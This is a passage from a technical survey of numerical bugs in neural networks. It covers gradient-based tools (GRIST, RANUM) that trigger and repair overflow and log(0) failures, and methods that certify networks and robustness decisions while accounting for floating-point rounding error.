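2. The derivative of the loss with respect to the first score is 0.095 − 1 = −0.905. Multiplying by the first input, 5.635, gives −5.10 for the weight that connects them.
3. Subtracting this derivative moves the weight from −0.1 to 5.00. The other weights move to 5 or −5 in the same way, and the biases move to 0.905 and −0.905.

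These are almost exactly the weights in the unit test, so the input (10, −10) makes the trained network fail.

A system test takes a single training step and assumes that the training data contain only this example or copies of it, whereas ordinary training takes many steps on varied data. The test therefore proves that training can reach the failing weights, but not that training on a realistic dataset would. Li and colleagues chose a single step because it lets a developer trace a bad weight directly to the gradient that caused it.

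### Searching with gradients

*Exposing Numerical Bugs in Deep Learning via Gradient Back-Propagation* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presented GRIST, a tool that searches for values that cause a failure, using the same gradient calculations that train networks. GRIST adjusts the training inputs and any randomly generated values to bring an operation closer to failure.

For an operation that requires x > c, GRIST measures the distance to failure as f = x − c. For a logarithm, c is 0. GRIST then repeatedly updates each input value v:

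new v = clip(v − ε × sign(∂f/∂v)).

Here ε is the step size, which was 0.15 in the experiments, and clipping keeps v within its legal range. In one MNIST program, this procedure changed the pixels of the training images to push a softmax probability down to 0, which makes its logarithm fail.

If the program loads a value only once, GRIST treats f as a straight line and jumps directly to the point of failure. For example, one program divided by a random number between 0 and 16. The derivative of the divisor with respect to that number was 1, so GRIST set the number to 0.

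Yan and colleagues also assembled the benchmark of 79 defects on which Li and colleagues later tested RANUM. GRIST triggered 78 of the defects within 30 minutes each, including 56 previously unknown ones. When the researchers ran the programs ten times with their original data, 34 of the defects never appeared, so ordinary test runs can easily miss a defect.

The defect that GRIST missed was in an exponential. The search pushed the exponential's input close to the overflow threshold but not past it. With a time limit of one hour, GRIST did trigger the overflow, after 58 minutes on average.

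### Random starts and system tests

GRIST starts from the program's own data and starting weights, which may be far from any failure. RANUM first draws 100 random combinations of inputs and weights. If none causes a failure, it starts a gradient search from the one closest to failure.

To turn the result into a system test, RANUM needs a training example that produces the failing weights w. If the network starts with weights w0 and takes one training step with learning rate γ, the gradient of the loss L for that example must satisfy

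∇L = (w0 − w)/γ.

The right-hand side is known, so RANUM searches for an example that produces this gradient. It adapts an attack designed to reconstruct private training data from gradients. The search needs second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere for ReLU. RANUM therefore uses the gradient of softplus in place of ReLU's during the search, then checks the example on the unmodified network.

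Li and colleagues ran each method ten times on each of the 79 defects:

| Test | Method | Successful runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | RANUM | 790 of 790 | 6.66 s |
| Unit | GRIST | 766 of 790 | 115.30 s |
| System | RANUM | 733 of 790 (92.78%) | 17.31 s |
| System | Random sampling | 649 of 790 (82.15%) | 334.14 s |

Most of these defects are easy to trigger when the search can choose the weights freely. Random draws without gradients produced a unit test in all but 30 runs. GRIST's 24 failures came from three defects. One of these, the exponential that GRIST had missed before, also took more than 80 percent of RANUM's total time on unit tests.

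RANUM's 57 failures on system tests came from six defects. In four of them, operations such as minimum, maximum and softmax passed back little or no gradient to guide the search. The other two were divisions that fail only when the divisor is very close to zero, and the search rarely found inputs that made it so.

Li and colleagues advise users to look for a system test first, and say that an architecture may not need a repair if RANUM finds none. This is a reasonable way to decide which defects to repair first, but failing to find a system test is not enough to certify an architecture. RANUM never found a system test for four of the known defects, although it found unit tests for all of them.

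### Soft assertions

GRIST and RANUM need a formula for each operation's invalid range, which is hard to write for complicated functions such as matrix inversion. Sharmin and colleagues tried to work out by hand the failure conditions of the 61 unstable functions in their database and succeeded for only 11. Their tool instead uses the small predictive models from the previous section, which they call soft assertions and built for 25 of the functions.

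The training data come from running each function separately on many inputs. If a function fails at 10 but works at 30, for example, 30 is labeled "decrease" and 10 is labeled "no change". For each function, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, learns to predict these labels.

When an application reaches one of these functions, the soft assertion outputs which way to change the value, and the tool uses gradients to find a change to the application's input that moves the value in that direction. The tool also records earlier attempts, so if the output was "increase" at 10 and "decrease" at 100, it searches between them.

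If the prediction is "no change", the tool runs the function. Depending on the function, it then checks the result for infinity, NaN or an impossible value, or compares it with the result from a more stable formula or algorithm, another library or a wider number format. For example, the remainder when 1,933,053,808 is divided by 53 is 19, but float32 gives 35 because 1,933,053,808 is rounded to the nearest float32 number, 1,933,053,824, before the division.

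Because of this check, a wrong prediction wastes time but does not cause a false report. The predictions were often wrong, with an average F1 score (an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect) between 0.61 and 0.67, depending on the training data. Even so, the tool took 0.65 seconds on average to trigger a benchmark defect, compared with 2.2 seconds for RANUM and 44 seconds for GRIST. It also found 13 new defects in programs from GitHub, of which RANUM and GRIST each found three. Developers had confirmed one of the 13 when the paper appeared.

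One of the 13 was in a network that detects tumours in brain scans. It gave several tumour images a probability of about 0.499, so it classified them as healthy. Sharmin and colleagues traced the error to the method for choosing starting weights, which led to small or negative values that ReLU turned into zeros. With a different method, the network classified the images correctly.

This was probably not a numerical defect, because ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 even in exact arithmetic, and none of these steps involves overflow or NaN. Retraining the network from different starting weights could by itself have changed its predictions.

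### Repair as a condition on values

Li and colleagues located developers' repairs for 13 defects from an earlier study and found that 12 of them, directly or in effect, kept some value within an interval. RANUM therefore suggests repairs of the form

l ≤ value ≤ u.

The condition can apply to the network's inputs, to its weights or to the value that enters the failing operation. A program can enforce it by clipping. For a trained model with fixed weights, an engineer can instead check that the weights satisfy it.

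Other software may need different repairs. Rathnasuriya and colleagues studied precision bugs in GPU programs, a category that includes overflow, underflow, rounding and conversion errors. They report that developers changed the precision in 39.3 percent of cases, converted values to another type in 32.9 percent and added checks in 27.8 percent.

A narrow interval makes failures easier to rule out but restricts the network more. RANUM looks for a wide interval that still prevents the failure. It describes the width by s, the fraction of the valid range that the interval keeps, and proceeds as follows:

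1. It starts with s = 1, so each interval covers its whole valid range.
2. It moves the centre of each interval in the direction that takes the failing operation's bounds away from the invalid range. It then sets the interval's width to s times that of the valid range and cuts off any part outside the valid range.
3. It reruns the interval analysis. If the operation is now safe, it stops. Otherwise it multiplies s by 0.9 and repeats from step 2, up to 1,000 times.

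The result may not be the widest interval that works. RANUM uses only the sign of each gradient because the sizes can be misleading. For example, the gradient of log(x) at x = 10^10 is 10^-10, so ordinary gradient descent would hardly move.

Li and colleagues counted a repair as successful if the analysis then found no defects and 1,000 random samples caused no failure. The number of successes out of 79 depended on where RANUM could apply the condition:

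| Condition applies to | RANUM | Ordinary gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and inputs | 79 | 57 |
| Weights only | 72 | 43 |
| Inputs only | 37 | 29 |

A company that publishes a model can restrict its weights, while users can usually restrict only the inputs. The results suggest that the company is better able to repair these defects.

The repairs can be very restrictive. With conditions on both weights and inputs, RANUM needed about 30 rounds on average, which reduces s to about 5 percent. A weight that could range from −10 to 10 is then confined to an interval about 1 wide. The slowest case took 53 rounds, which reduces s to about 0.4 percent. If the condition can go anywhere, RANUM tends to put it just before the failing operation, where clipping changes only values that would have caused a failure.

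### Comparison with developers' repairs

Li and colleagues compared RANUM's repairs with developers' repairs on the 53 GitHub defects from the previous section. Thirteen of these cases needed no repair. They included the projects with fixed weights or test inputs, defects that someone had planted to test a debugging tool, and failures that occur only if a randomly chosen divisor falls extremely close to zero.

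For the other 40, they rated RANUM's repair as better in 30 cases, equivalent in 7 and worse or impractical in 3. Counting 37 of the 40 repairs as at least equivalent may overstate how well RANUM performs, because the 30 "better" cases include defects that developers had not repaired at all. In other cases, developers had only made failure less likely, for example by lowering the learning rate. The judges were also two of RANUM's authors, although Li and colleagues published a log of each case with the tool's code so others can check the ratings.

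In one of the three remaining cases, RANUM's condition restricted some weights to a range of less than 0.1, which would severely limit what the network could learn. In the other two, the developers had added a small constant to the input of a logarithm, which works better in training than clipping.

### Clipping or adding a small constant

Clipping the input of a logarithm at 10^-6 and adding 10^-6 to it both prevent log(0), but they have different effects on the gradient:

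| x | log, clipped | Gradient, clipped | log(x + 10^-6) | Gradient, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13.82 | 0 | −13.82 | 1,000,000 |
| 10^-7 | −13.82 | 0 | −13.72 | 909,091 |
| 10^-5 | −11.51 | 100,000 | −11.42 | 90,909 |
| 0.5 | −0.693147 | 2 | −0.693145 | 1.999996 |

Below the limit, clipping returns the same result for every x, so the gradient is 0. If x is the probability of the correct class, training then gets no signal from the examples the network gets most wrong. Adding a constant keeps the gradient, although a gradient of 1,000,000 would overflow in float16. It also slightly changes every result, while clipping leaves values above the limit unchanged, so clipping is often better for inference.

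Adding a constant works only if x cannot fall below zero by more than that constant. It would not fix the slightly negative variance in the earlier float16 example, but clipping would.

Rounding can also remove the constant. Yan and colleagues describe a program that computed log(10^-10 + 1 − x), where x was the output of a sigmoid, a function with values between 0 and 1. In float32, 10^-10 + 1 rounds to 1, so at x = 1 the program still takes the logarithm of 0. This is enough to explain the failure, though Yan and colleagues attribute it to a sigmoid output between 1 + 10^-8 and 1 + 10^-7, a range in which float32 has no numbers. Computing 1 − x before adding 10^-10 would have worked.

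A constant added in the wrong place may keep the result finite but not the gradient. Another program in the same paper divided by √(variance) + ε, which is never zero. When the variance was 0, however, the derivative of the square root was infinite and training produced NaN. Dividing by √(variance + ε) avoids this because the derivative at zero variance is then finite, about 158 for ε = 10^-5.

### Checking a suggested repair by hand

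A repair that is valid in exact arithmetic can fail in the deployment format. For the two-input classifier, Li and colleagues give an example of a repair that limits each input to [−1, 1]. The weights and biases can still be anything from −10 to 10. Suppose both inputs are 1, the weights and bias for the first score are all 10, and those for the second are all −10. The scores are then 30 and −30. With the usual shifted softmax, a float32 program does the following:

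1. It subtracts the larger score and takes exponentials, which gives 1 and exp(−60), or about 8.8 × 10^-27.
2. It adds them and gets exactly 1, because float32 rounds away anything up to 2^-24, or about 6 × 10^-8, when adding it to 1.
3. It divides 1 by 1, so the first probability p is exactly 1.
4. It computes 1 − p = 0, and the logarithm is minus infinity.

The repair does protect the other logarithm, log p, because the smallest probability, 8.8 × 10^-27, is well within the float32 range.

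Limiting the inputs alone cannot repair log(1 − p) in float32. With two classes, softmax returns exactly 1 once the scores differ by about 16.6 (24 ln 2). If all the weights are 0 and the biases are 10 and −10, the scores differ by 20 whatever the input is. An overview diagram by Li and colleagues gives another example, which clips the scores to [0, 40] before softmax. This also fails, because scores of 40 and 0 give a probability of exactly 1.

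The repair looks valid because the softmax rule in the paper's supplement puts p at no more than about 1 − 8.8 × 10^-27. The supplement gives no rule for subtraction, but the usual interval rule then puts 1 − p at no less than about 8.8 × 10^-27, far above the logarithm's invalid range. As in the previous section's example, these bounds don't account for the program's own rounding.

This calculation does not prove that RANUM would accept the repair. A tool that evaluated the same rules in float32 or float64 would also round its upper bound for p to 1 and reject the repair. Random testing would probably find the failure, since roughly one in ten random choices of weights, biases and limited inputs triggers it. The mistake may therefore affect only the printed examples.

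Li and colleagues also suggest keeping the input of each logarithm at 10^-38 or above. In float32, this prevents the failure regardless of how the earlier steps round. The hardware must keep subnormals, because 10^-38 is slightly below the smallest normal number. The result is finite but inaccurate. For scores of 30 and −30, the program returns −87.5 instead of −60.

Rewriting the formula gives an accurate result. If p is the probability of one of two classes, 1 − p is the probability of the other, so the program can use the combined log-softmax formula. For these scores, the formula gives −30 − 30 − log(1 + exp(−60)), which evaluates to −60 in float32.

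## Certifying a trained network with rounding error counted

The earlier examples of log(1 − p) showed that a certificate for the real program must count the network's own rounding errors. Murray does this for trained ReLU networks. The method proves that no value overflows and bounds the deviation, which is the difference between the network's floating-point result and its exact-arithmetic result. It then uses that bound to prove that the decision stays the same.

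### Rounding error in one operation and in a dot product

The method combines the relative and absolute rounding errors from the first section in one formula. If an operation does not overflow, its computed result fl(x ∘ y) satisfies

fl(x ∘ y) = (x ∘ y)(1 + δ) + η, with |δ| ≤ u and |η| ≤ a.

Here δ is the relative error, u is the unit roundoff, and η is the absolute error of a subnormal product or quotient. The magnitude of η is at most a, where a, half the smallest subnormal number, is 2^-150 in float32 and 2^-25 in float16. At most one of δ and η is nonzero in any operation.

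A unit with n inputs computes the dot product w1z1 + … + wnzn. The program rounds each product once when it multiplies and at most n − 1 more times when it adds, so each product picks up at most n factors of the form (1 + δ). Together these factors change it by a relative error of at most

γ_n = (1 + u)^n − 1.

The error of the whole dot product is therefore at most

γ_n × (|w1z1| + … + |wnzn|) + c,

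where c = (1 + γ_(n−1)) × n × a allows for underflow in the products. This allowance is usually negligible. For 784 inputs it is about 0.00003 in float16 and far smaller in float32.

When n × u is small, γ_n is close to n × u. For 784 inputs in float32, it is about 0.00005. In float16, n × u is 0.38, but the errors compound and γ_n reaches 0.47. Many textbooks use the simpler formula (n × u)/(1 − n × u), which gives 0.62 in the float16 case and works only if n × u is below 1. *TAO* (2025) also uses this formula and applies such bounds to checking how a network was executed.

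### The overflow test

The overflow test follows the length of the vector that enters each layer, where length means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a layer with weights W and biases b, it uses four numbers:

- r is an upper bound on the length of the exact input vector, for every valid network input.
- D is an upper bound on the deviation of that vector. The vector that the program really uses therefore has length at most r + D.
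- S is an upper bound on the sum of magnitudes |w1z1| + … + |wnzn| in any of the layer's dot products. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most the length of the row of weights times the length of the input vector, so S is the length of the longest row times (r + D).
- M is an upper bound on any single product. It is the largest weight magnitude times (r + D).

Let F be the largest finite value of the format and B the largest bias magnitude. The layer cannot overflow if

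S(1 + γ_n) + c + B < F and M < F.

The left side of the first inequality is the largest dot product the program could compute, plus the largest bias. S adds magnitudes, so it accounts for large partial sums even when other terms cancel them. Adding the bias needs no extra allowance, because F is a representable number and an exact sum below F cannot round to infinity. With these formulas, the condition on S implies the condition on M, since no weight is larger than the length of its row.

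To move to the next layer, the method updates r and D. Write ‖W‖ for the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which multiplying by W can lengthen a vector, and |W| for the matrix of weight magnitudes. Then

new r = ‖W‖ r + ‖b‖,

new D = ‖W‖ D + γ_(n+1) ‖|W|‖ (r + D) + u‖b‖ + c′.

The first term of the new D is the old deviation, which the layer may magnify. The second is the rounding error newly introduced by the dot products and the bias addition. It uses |W| because rounding errors may not cancel even where the products do. The third term comes from the biases, and c′ is another small allowance for underflow. ReLU adds no term because a computer evaluates it exactly and it never increases a length or a distance.

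The overflow test and the deviation bound D depend on each other. Testing a layer requires D, because the layer receives computed values rather than exact ones. The formula for the new D holds only if nothing in the layer overflowed, because the error model assumes no overflow. The method therefore alternates between the two. It starts with D = 0, since the network receives its input exactly, and tests the first layer. If the test passes, the error model holds for that layer and gives the D needed to test the second. Each step relies only on earlier steps, so the argument is not circular.

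### A worked example

For example, a network might take images of 784 pixels, each between 0 and 1. The longest possible input vector has length √784 = 28, so a ball of radius 28 centred at zero contains every valid image, and r starts at 28. Suppose every row of weights has length 2 and no bias exceeds 1 in magnitude. In the first layer, S is 2 × 28 = 56. The largest possible value is then 56 × 1.00005 + 1, or about 57, in float32, and 56 × 1.47 + 1, or about 83, in float16.

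The calculation for later layers also uses the spectral norms. Suppose each layer has 128 units, ‖W‖ is 4 and ‖|W|‖ is 18, which is roughly what random weights give in a 128-by-128 layer. The bias vector then has length at most √128, or about 11.3. After the first layer, r is 4 × 28 + 11.3 = 123.3. D is about 0.00005 × 18 × 28, or 0.024, in float32 and about 0.47 × 18 × 28, or 235, in float16.

| Layer | r | D, float32 | D, float16 | Largest value, float32 | Largest value, float16 |
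|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 57 | 83 |
| 2 | 123 | 0.024 | 235 | 248 | 765 |
| 3 | 505 | 0.11 | 1,361 | 1,010 | 3,973 |
| 4 | 2,030 | 0.52 | 7,627 | 4,061 | 20,560 |
| 5 | 8,130 | 2.3 | 41,800 | 16,265 | 106,000 |

In float16, the first four layers pass the test. The fifth fails because its bound of 106,000 exceeds 65,504, the largest finite float16 value. Most of that bound is allowance for rounding, since in exact arithmetic it would be about 16,000. In float32, about 60 such layers would pass.

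In the float16 columns, the certificate proves that all values in the second layer are finite, but it gives no useful bound on their accuracy because the deviation bound at the layer's input, 235, exceeds the length of the exact vector, which is at most 123.

### Extending the certificate to a range of weights

The overflow test applies to one trained model, but it can also cover an architecture. Every term in the conditions stays the same or grows when a norm of the weights or biases grows, so if one network passes, every network with the same layer sizes and smaller norms passes too. An engineer can set caps on the norms, run the test once at those caps, and then check only that the norms of the trained weights and biases stay within them.

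Caps on the row lengths and biases are enough to certify a network, because the row lengths limit the spectral norms. If a layer has m rows of length at most R, both ‖W‖ and ‖|W|‖ are at most R√m. With 128 rows of length at most 2, both norms are at most about 22.6. The example network then passes the test for 28 layers in float32 and three in float16, whatever the individual weights are. Training software could enforce these caps by shrinking any row that becomes too long. The certificate would cover only inference, since the test does not bound gradients.

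### Where the worst case stops being useful

The bounds loosen as n × u grows. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, γ_n is about 0.0002 in float32 and 6.4 in float16. An error of up to 6.4 times the sum of magnitudes leaves even the sign of the result unknown. Murray's certifier rejects any network that has a layer with n × u of 1 or more, which means at least 2,048 inputs in float16, 256 in bfloat16, or almost 17 million in float32.

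These limits assume the program also adds in the narrow format. A float32 accumulator would keep γ_n near 0.0002 for 4,096 inputs, with one more rounding when the program converts the result back to float16. The theory does not yet cover this kind of arithmetic, and Murray names it as future work.

### Backward error and probabilistic bounds

Some analyses reduce the dependence on n by assuming that rounding errors behave randomly. Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, give bounds of both kinds. They first prove a worst-case result about backward error, which measures how much one would have to change the weights for exact arithmetic to give the computed output. For each layer, a relative change in the weights of about

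(n + ℓ/κ) u

is enough. Here ℓu limits the relative error of the activation function φ, and κ = |zφ′(z)/φ(z)| is its condition number, which measures how strongly a small relative change in the input z affects the output.

As El arar and colleagues point out, this bound has the advantage of depending mainly on layer sizes and hardly at all on the weights' values. To estimate the error in the output, one has to multiply the bound by the condition number of the whole network, and the result holds only to first order.

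The term ℓ/κ can become very large where an activation is flat. For tanh, Beuzeville and colleagues found ℓ = 2. At z = 5, κ is about 0.0009, so the activation contributes as much to the bound as 2,200 additions. Rounding hardly affects the output of tanh there, but reproducing even a tiny output error would take a large change in the weights. Beuzeville and colleagues assume that κ is never 0, and argue that this is harmless because a function with κ = 0 is constant. *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (2026) objects that the bound diverges near any point where κ is 0. GELU, the activation in GPT-2, is not constant but has such a point near −0.75, where its slope is 0.

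The probabilistic bound replaces n with λ√n, where λ sets the level of confidence. *Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2024) credits Higham and Mary with the first rigorous result of this type, which treats rounding errors as independent random variables with mean zero. Beuzeville and colleagues make the slightly weaker assumption that each error has mean zero whatever the earlier errors were, which stochastic rounding satisfies.

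The gain is large in low precision, where *Deterministic and Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Mixed-Precision Arithmetic* (2024) describes worst-case bounds as very pessimistic. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, setting λ = 8.8 lowers the float16 bound from 6.4 to about 0.32, and the theorem gives a probability of failure below one in a billion for the matrix product. Beuzeville and colleagues set λ = 1 in their experiments, which makes the bound much smaller. However, the formula for the probability that the bound holds then gives a negative number, so the theorem provides no guarantee.

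Ordinary rounding to nearest can break the assumption. For example, a float16 sum of 4,096 ones stops at 2,048, as described earlier. The relative error is 50 percent, which exceeds the probabilistic bound of 32 percent but not the worst-case bound. Qiu and Yao found an example in real training, where rounding in bfloat16 attention was biased.

A further bound applies to networks whose weights and inputs behave like independent random numbers, with weights that average zero. It replaces n with a constant of about 2.5, so the error no longer grows with the width of the layer. This may explain why very wide networks often work well in low precision. The bound is weak support for a certificate, though, because some valid inputs are not random.

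These backward-error and probabilistic results also assume that no operation overflows or underflows, and they describe one run on one input. A certificate needs a bound that holds for all valid inputs at once, which a small probability of failure on each input does not provide. These results are more useful for choosing a format or predicting typical accuracy.

Transformers need further rules for normalisation and attention. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) derives a worst-case bound for a whole transformer by combining bounds for its parts. For example, a normalisation layer adds a relative error of about 3.5u plus half the error bound for a dot product of the same length. The formulas leave the terms of order u² unspecified, so an engineer would have to bound them before using the result as a certificate.

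### Tracking absolute and relative error together

A tool can attach an error bound to every number and update it at each operation, instead of deriving one formula for a whole layer. *A Framework for Semi-Automatic Precision and Accuracy Analysis* (Lauter and Volkova, 2020) presents such a tool for TensorFlow and Keras models. The tool combines interval analysis with a form of affine arithmetic, which expresses each computed value as the exact value plus a bounded error term.

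The tool tracks both an absolute and a relative error bound for each number, because sometimes only one of them is finite. In the earlier example of 100 − 99, cancellation can turn a relative error of 1 percent in each number into 199 percent in the result. For 100 − 100, no relative bound would exist, but the absolute bound would still be about 2. Division can instead make the absolute bound infinite. The tool keeps whichever bounds are finite and uses one to tighten the other.

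Lauter and Volkova analyse softmax using the fact that an absolute error in an exponent becomes a relative error in the result. They show that, under mild conditions, the relative error in each probability is at most 5.5 times the largest absolute error in the scores, regardless of the number of classes. If the winning class always has a probability of at least 0.6, their analysis allows a relative error of 9.1 percent in the probabilities, and therefore an absolute error of about 0.0165 in the scores.

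They applied the tool to three networks. With eight bits of precision, as in bfloat16, the relative error was at most 2.7 percent for an MNIST classifier and 9.0 percent for MobileNet, an image classifier with 28 convolutional layers. Both are within the 9.1 percent limit. The analysis took 12 seconds per class for MNIST, 4.2 hours per class for MobileNet, and a tenth of a second for the third network, a small pendulum controller.

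These results rest on strong assumptions. The tool uses the rounding model that ignores overflow and underflow, so it does not show that the values would fit in bfloat16. The user must also establish separately that the winning probability never falls below 0.6. Lauter and Volkova ran the tool on one representative image per class and considered that sufficient, but they give no proof that the resulting error bound holds for the rest of the class. They also acknowledge that they may have made mistakes when coding the error rules by hand.

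### From a deviation bound to an unchanged decision

A classifier's margin over a rival class is the winning class's score minus the rival's score. The decision stays the same as long as every margin is positive. A robustness certificate proves that the decision stays the same for every input within a distance ε of a given input x.

One way to prove this uses a Lipschitz constant L, a number such that moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most L × d. In exact arithmetic, x is robust if

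margin at x > L × ε

for every rival class. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, present a program that performs this check. To find L, it multiplies the spectral norms of all layers but the last by the length of the difference between two rows of the last layer. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove that the code is correct.

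The program computes with exact fractions to avoid rounding errors of its own. An earlier certifier used floating-point numbers and could compute a Lipschitz constant of 0 for networks with very small weights, in which case the check passes for any positive margin and any ε. Tobler and colleagues also found two programming errors in that certifier. On one manipulated MNIST network, it reported that 98.42 percent of 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust. The researchers found counterexamples for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

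Exact fractions do not help with rounding in the network itself. The proof treats the network as a function in exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds at x and at every nearby input. Murray therefore subtracts two error terms:

computed margin at x − L × ε − (E1 + E2) > 0.

E1 bounds the rounding error of the margin at x, and E2 bounds it at any other input within ε of x. To compute each, the method multiplies the deviation bound D for the last hidden layer by the effect of the output layer, then adds the rounding error introduced in that layer. The overflow test must also pass for every input within ε of x.

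Suppose the computed margin is 2, L is 4, ε is 0.3, E1 is 0.05 and E2 is 0.06. The certificate holds because 2 − 4 × 0.3 − 0.05 − 0.06 = 0.69, which is positive. With a margin of 1.25, the exact-arithmetic check would pass by 0.05, but the corrected check fails because the rounding errors could total 0.11.

The corrected check also proves that rounding does not change the decision. The exact margin at x is at least the computed margin minus E1, and moving the input lowers it by at most L × ε. If the check passes, the exact margin stays above E2 throughout the region, so exact arithmetic and the floating-point program pick the same class for every input there.

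### Using float64 measurements before deployment

Worst-case deviation bounds are often far larger than the true deviation. An engineer certifying a known set of inputs before deployment can also run the network in float64 on each input and measure how far the float32 activations differ from the float64 ones. The true deviation is at most this measured difference plus the float64 run's own error bound, which is tiny.

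The measurement applies only to x, so it can replace only the worst-case deviation in E1. For the surrounding inputs, Murray uses the float64 run to tighten r. The length of a layer's exact output at any input within ε of x is at most the measured length at x, plus the most that an input change of ε can move the output, plus the float64 error bound. This r is usually much smaller than the one from multiplying norms layer by layer, and it gives a smaller deviation bound for the whole region.

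### False certificates from exact-arithmetic checkers

A Lipschitz check is already cautious because it assumes that the network is equally sensitive everywhere. Murray tested whether this caution absorbs the rounding errors by searching for inputs that the verified certifier had declared robust even though a differently classified input lay within the certified distance.

The search found false certificates for ordinary float32 classifiers of handwritten digits, clothing and small colour images, but only at distances far too small to matter in practice. The distances were larger in lower-precision formats and could matter there. A search from the test images found no false certificates for the ordinary float32 models at the standard radii used to evaluate these networks.

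By contrast, the search refuted 24 of the 9,549 certificates issued for the deliberately altered MNIST network described in the first section, whose test accuracy had barely changed. It also refuted 204 certificates for a similarly altered clothing classifier and 370 for one trained on CIFAR-10. These are minimum counts, because the search can miss counterexamples.

For an honestly trained float32 network, rounding therefore seems unlikely to invalidate many robustness certificates. An engineer who receives a network from someone else cannot assume this, because good test accuracy does not rule out the problem. The corrected certifier rejected every false certificate it was tested on and issued none for the altered networks at the standard radii.

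### How many certificates survive

Murray evaluated the method on six float32 networks with five to twelve hidden layers. HIGGS is a physics dataset with two classes, and the two EMNIST datasets contain handwritten characters in 62 and 47 classes. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified robust in exact arithmetic, with worst-case rounding bounds, and with float64 measurements. The times are per input with the worst-case bounds.

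| Network | Exact arithmetic | Worst-case rounding | Float64 measurements | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 | 2.0 ms |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 | 3.8 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 | 5.7 ms |
| HIGGS, width 1,024 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 | 4.1 ms |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 | 3.5 ms |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 | 7.7 ms |

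Every network passed the overflow test comfortably in float32 and float64. The certificates that were lost failed because their margins were too small to cover the possible rounding error.

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because its images have 3,072 values, which makes their vectors much longer than EMNIST's, and the rounding bound grows with that length. The certified distance is also smaller. On average, the input vector was 207 times as long as the certified distance for CIFAR-10, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. The size of the network does not explain the loss, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and lost only about 1 percentage point.

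Width had a smaller effect. When the hidden layers of the HIGGS network grew from 128 to 1,024 units, the loss rose from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points, but with float64 measurements the loss stayed at or below 1.4 points.

Before certifying any input, the certifier has to bound the spectral norm of each layer. The square root of the sum of all squared weights is a simple bound, but it overestimated the norms of the hidden layers by a factor of 4 to 16, and multiplying these overestimates over many layers would have made every certificate useless. The certifier instead uses a tighter iterative method in float64 and adds a bound on its rounding error. For CIFAR-10 this took 19.5 seconds, while Tobler and colleagues' computation with exact fractions took tens of hours. The two results agreed to within about 4 parts in 100 billion per layer.

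### Comparison with ERAN

ERAN is a verifier from ETH Zurich that can also account for floating-point rounding. It uses linear bounds on each neuron instead of a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. Murray ran it on the five image networks and counted the test images that were both certified and correctly classified. In float32 mode, ERAN also does its own calculations in float32, which loosens its bounds. A modified version does them in float64 but undercounts the network's rounding errors, so its results favor ERAN.

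| Network | Murray, exact | Murray, float32 | ERAN, exact | ERAN, float32 | ERAN, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 90.46 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 0.02 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 0.02 | 3.00 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 0.00 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.00 | 0.69 |

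The float32 column for Murray's method includes the float64 measurements. On CIFAR-10, ERAN does better than Murray's method in exact arithmetic but worse when both tools count rounding. ERAN adds an error term to each product in its analysis, and these terms multiply through the layers, whereas Murray's method subtracts a single error bound from the final margin. Murray's method took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while the modified ERAN took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU.

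The comparison has some limits. ERAN measures distance by the largest change to any pixel, so it had to certify a smaller region than Murray's method did. The networks had also been trained to have small Lipschitz constants, which suits Murray's method. An ordinary network would probably receive far fewer certificates.

Neither tool certified a single input in float16. In float64, rounding cost neither of them any certificates.

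### What the certificate assumes

The theory covers activations that a computer evaluates exactly, such as ReLU and absolute value, but not sigmoid, tanh or GELU, whose computed values contain rounding errors. The evaluation covers only dense networks, in which every unit in a layer receives all of the layer's inputs. Murray expects that convolutions already fit the theory and that residual connections and normalisation would each need one more error term, but has not proved this. The method therefore cannot yet certify a transformer.

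The error model also assumes that the hardware keeps subnormal numbers. TensorFlow flushed them to zero in float32 on the test machine and has no supported way to turn this off. To cover flushing, the certificate can replace the constant a (2^-150 in float32) with the smallest normal number (2^-126) and allow an error of the same size in additions. It must also allow for subnormal inputs that the program treats as zero. The effect on float32 bounds is negligible, but the extension has been proved only on paper.

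Murray checked the main theory in Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, starting from a short list of standard facts about spectral norms. The certifier is about 2,000 lines of Python and has no such proof. AI tools helped write both, which does not matter for the proofs because Rocq checked them. Confidence in the Python code rests on manual review and on tests in which its exact-arithmetic part reproduced the output of the verified Dafny program.

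The evaluation ran each network one operation at a time on a single processor thread, after checking that the arithmetic matched the error model. Deployed software often fuses or reorders operations, so the certificate applies to it only if its arithmetic still satisfies the error model.

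## Preventing overflow in integer and encrypted inference

Many deployed networks don't use floating-point arithmetic. Phones, microcontrollers and custom chips often run networks on 8-bit or 4-bit integers to save memory and power, and some services run them on encrypted data. Neither integer nor encrypted arithmetic has an infinity or a NaN, so an overflow produces an ordinary number with no sign of an error. Designers who want a guarantee against overflow therefore tend to choose weights, bit widths or ranges that make every value fit, rather than trying to prove the finished network safe.

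### How a network computes with integers

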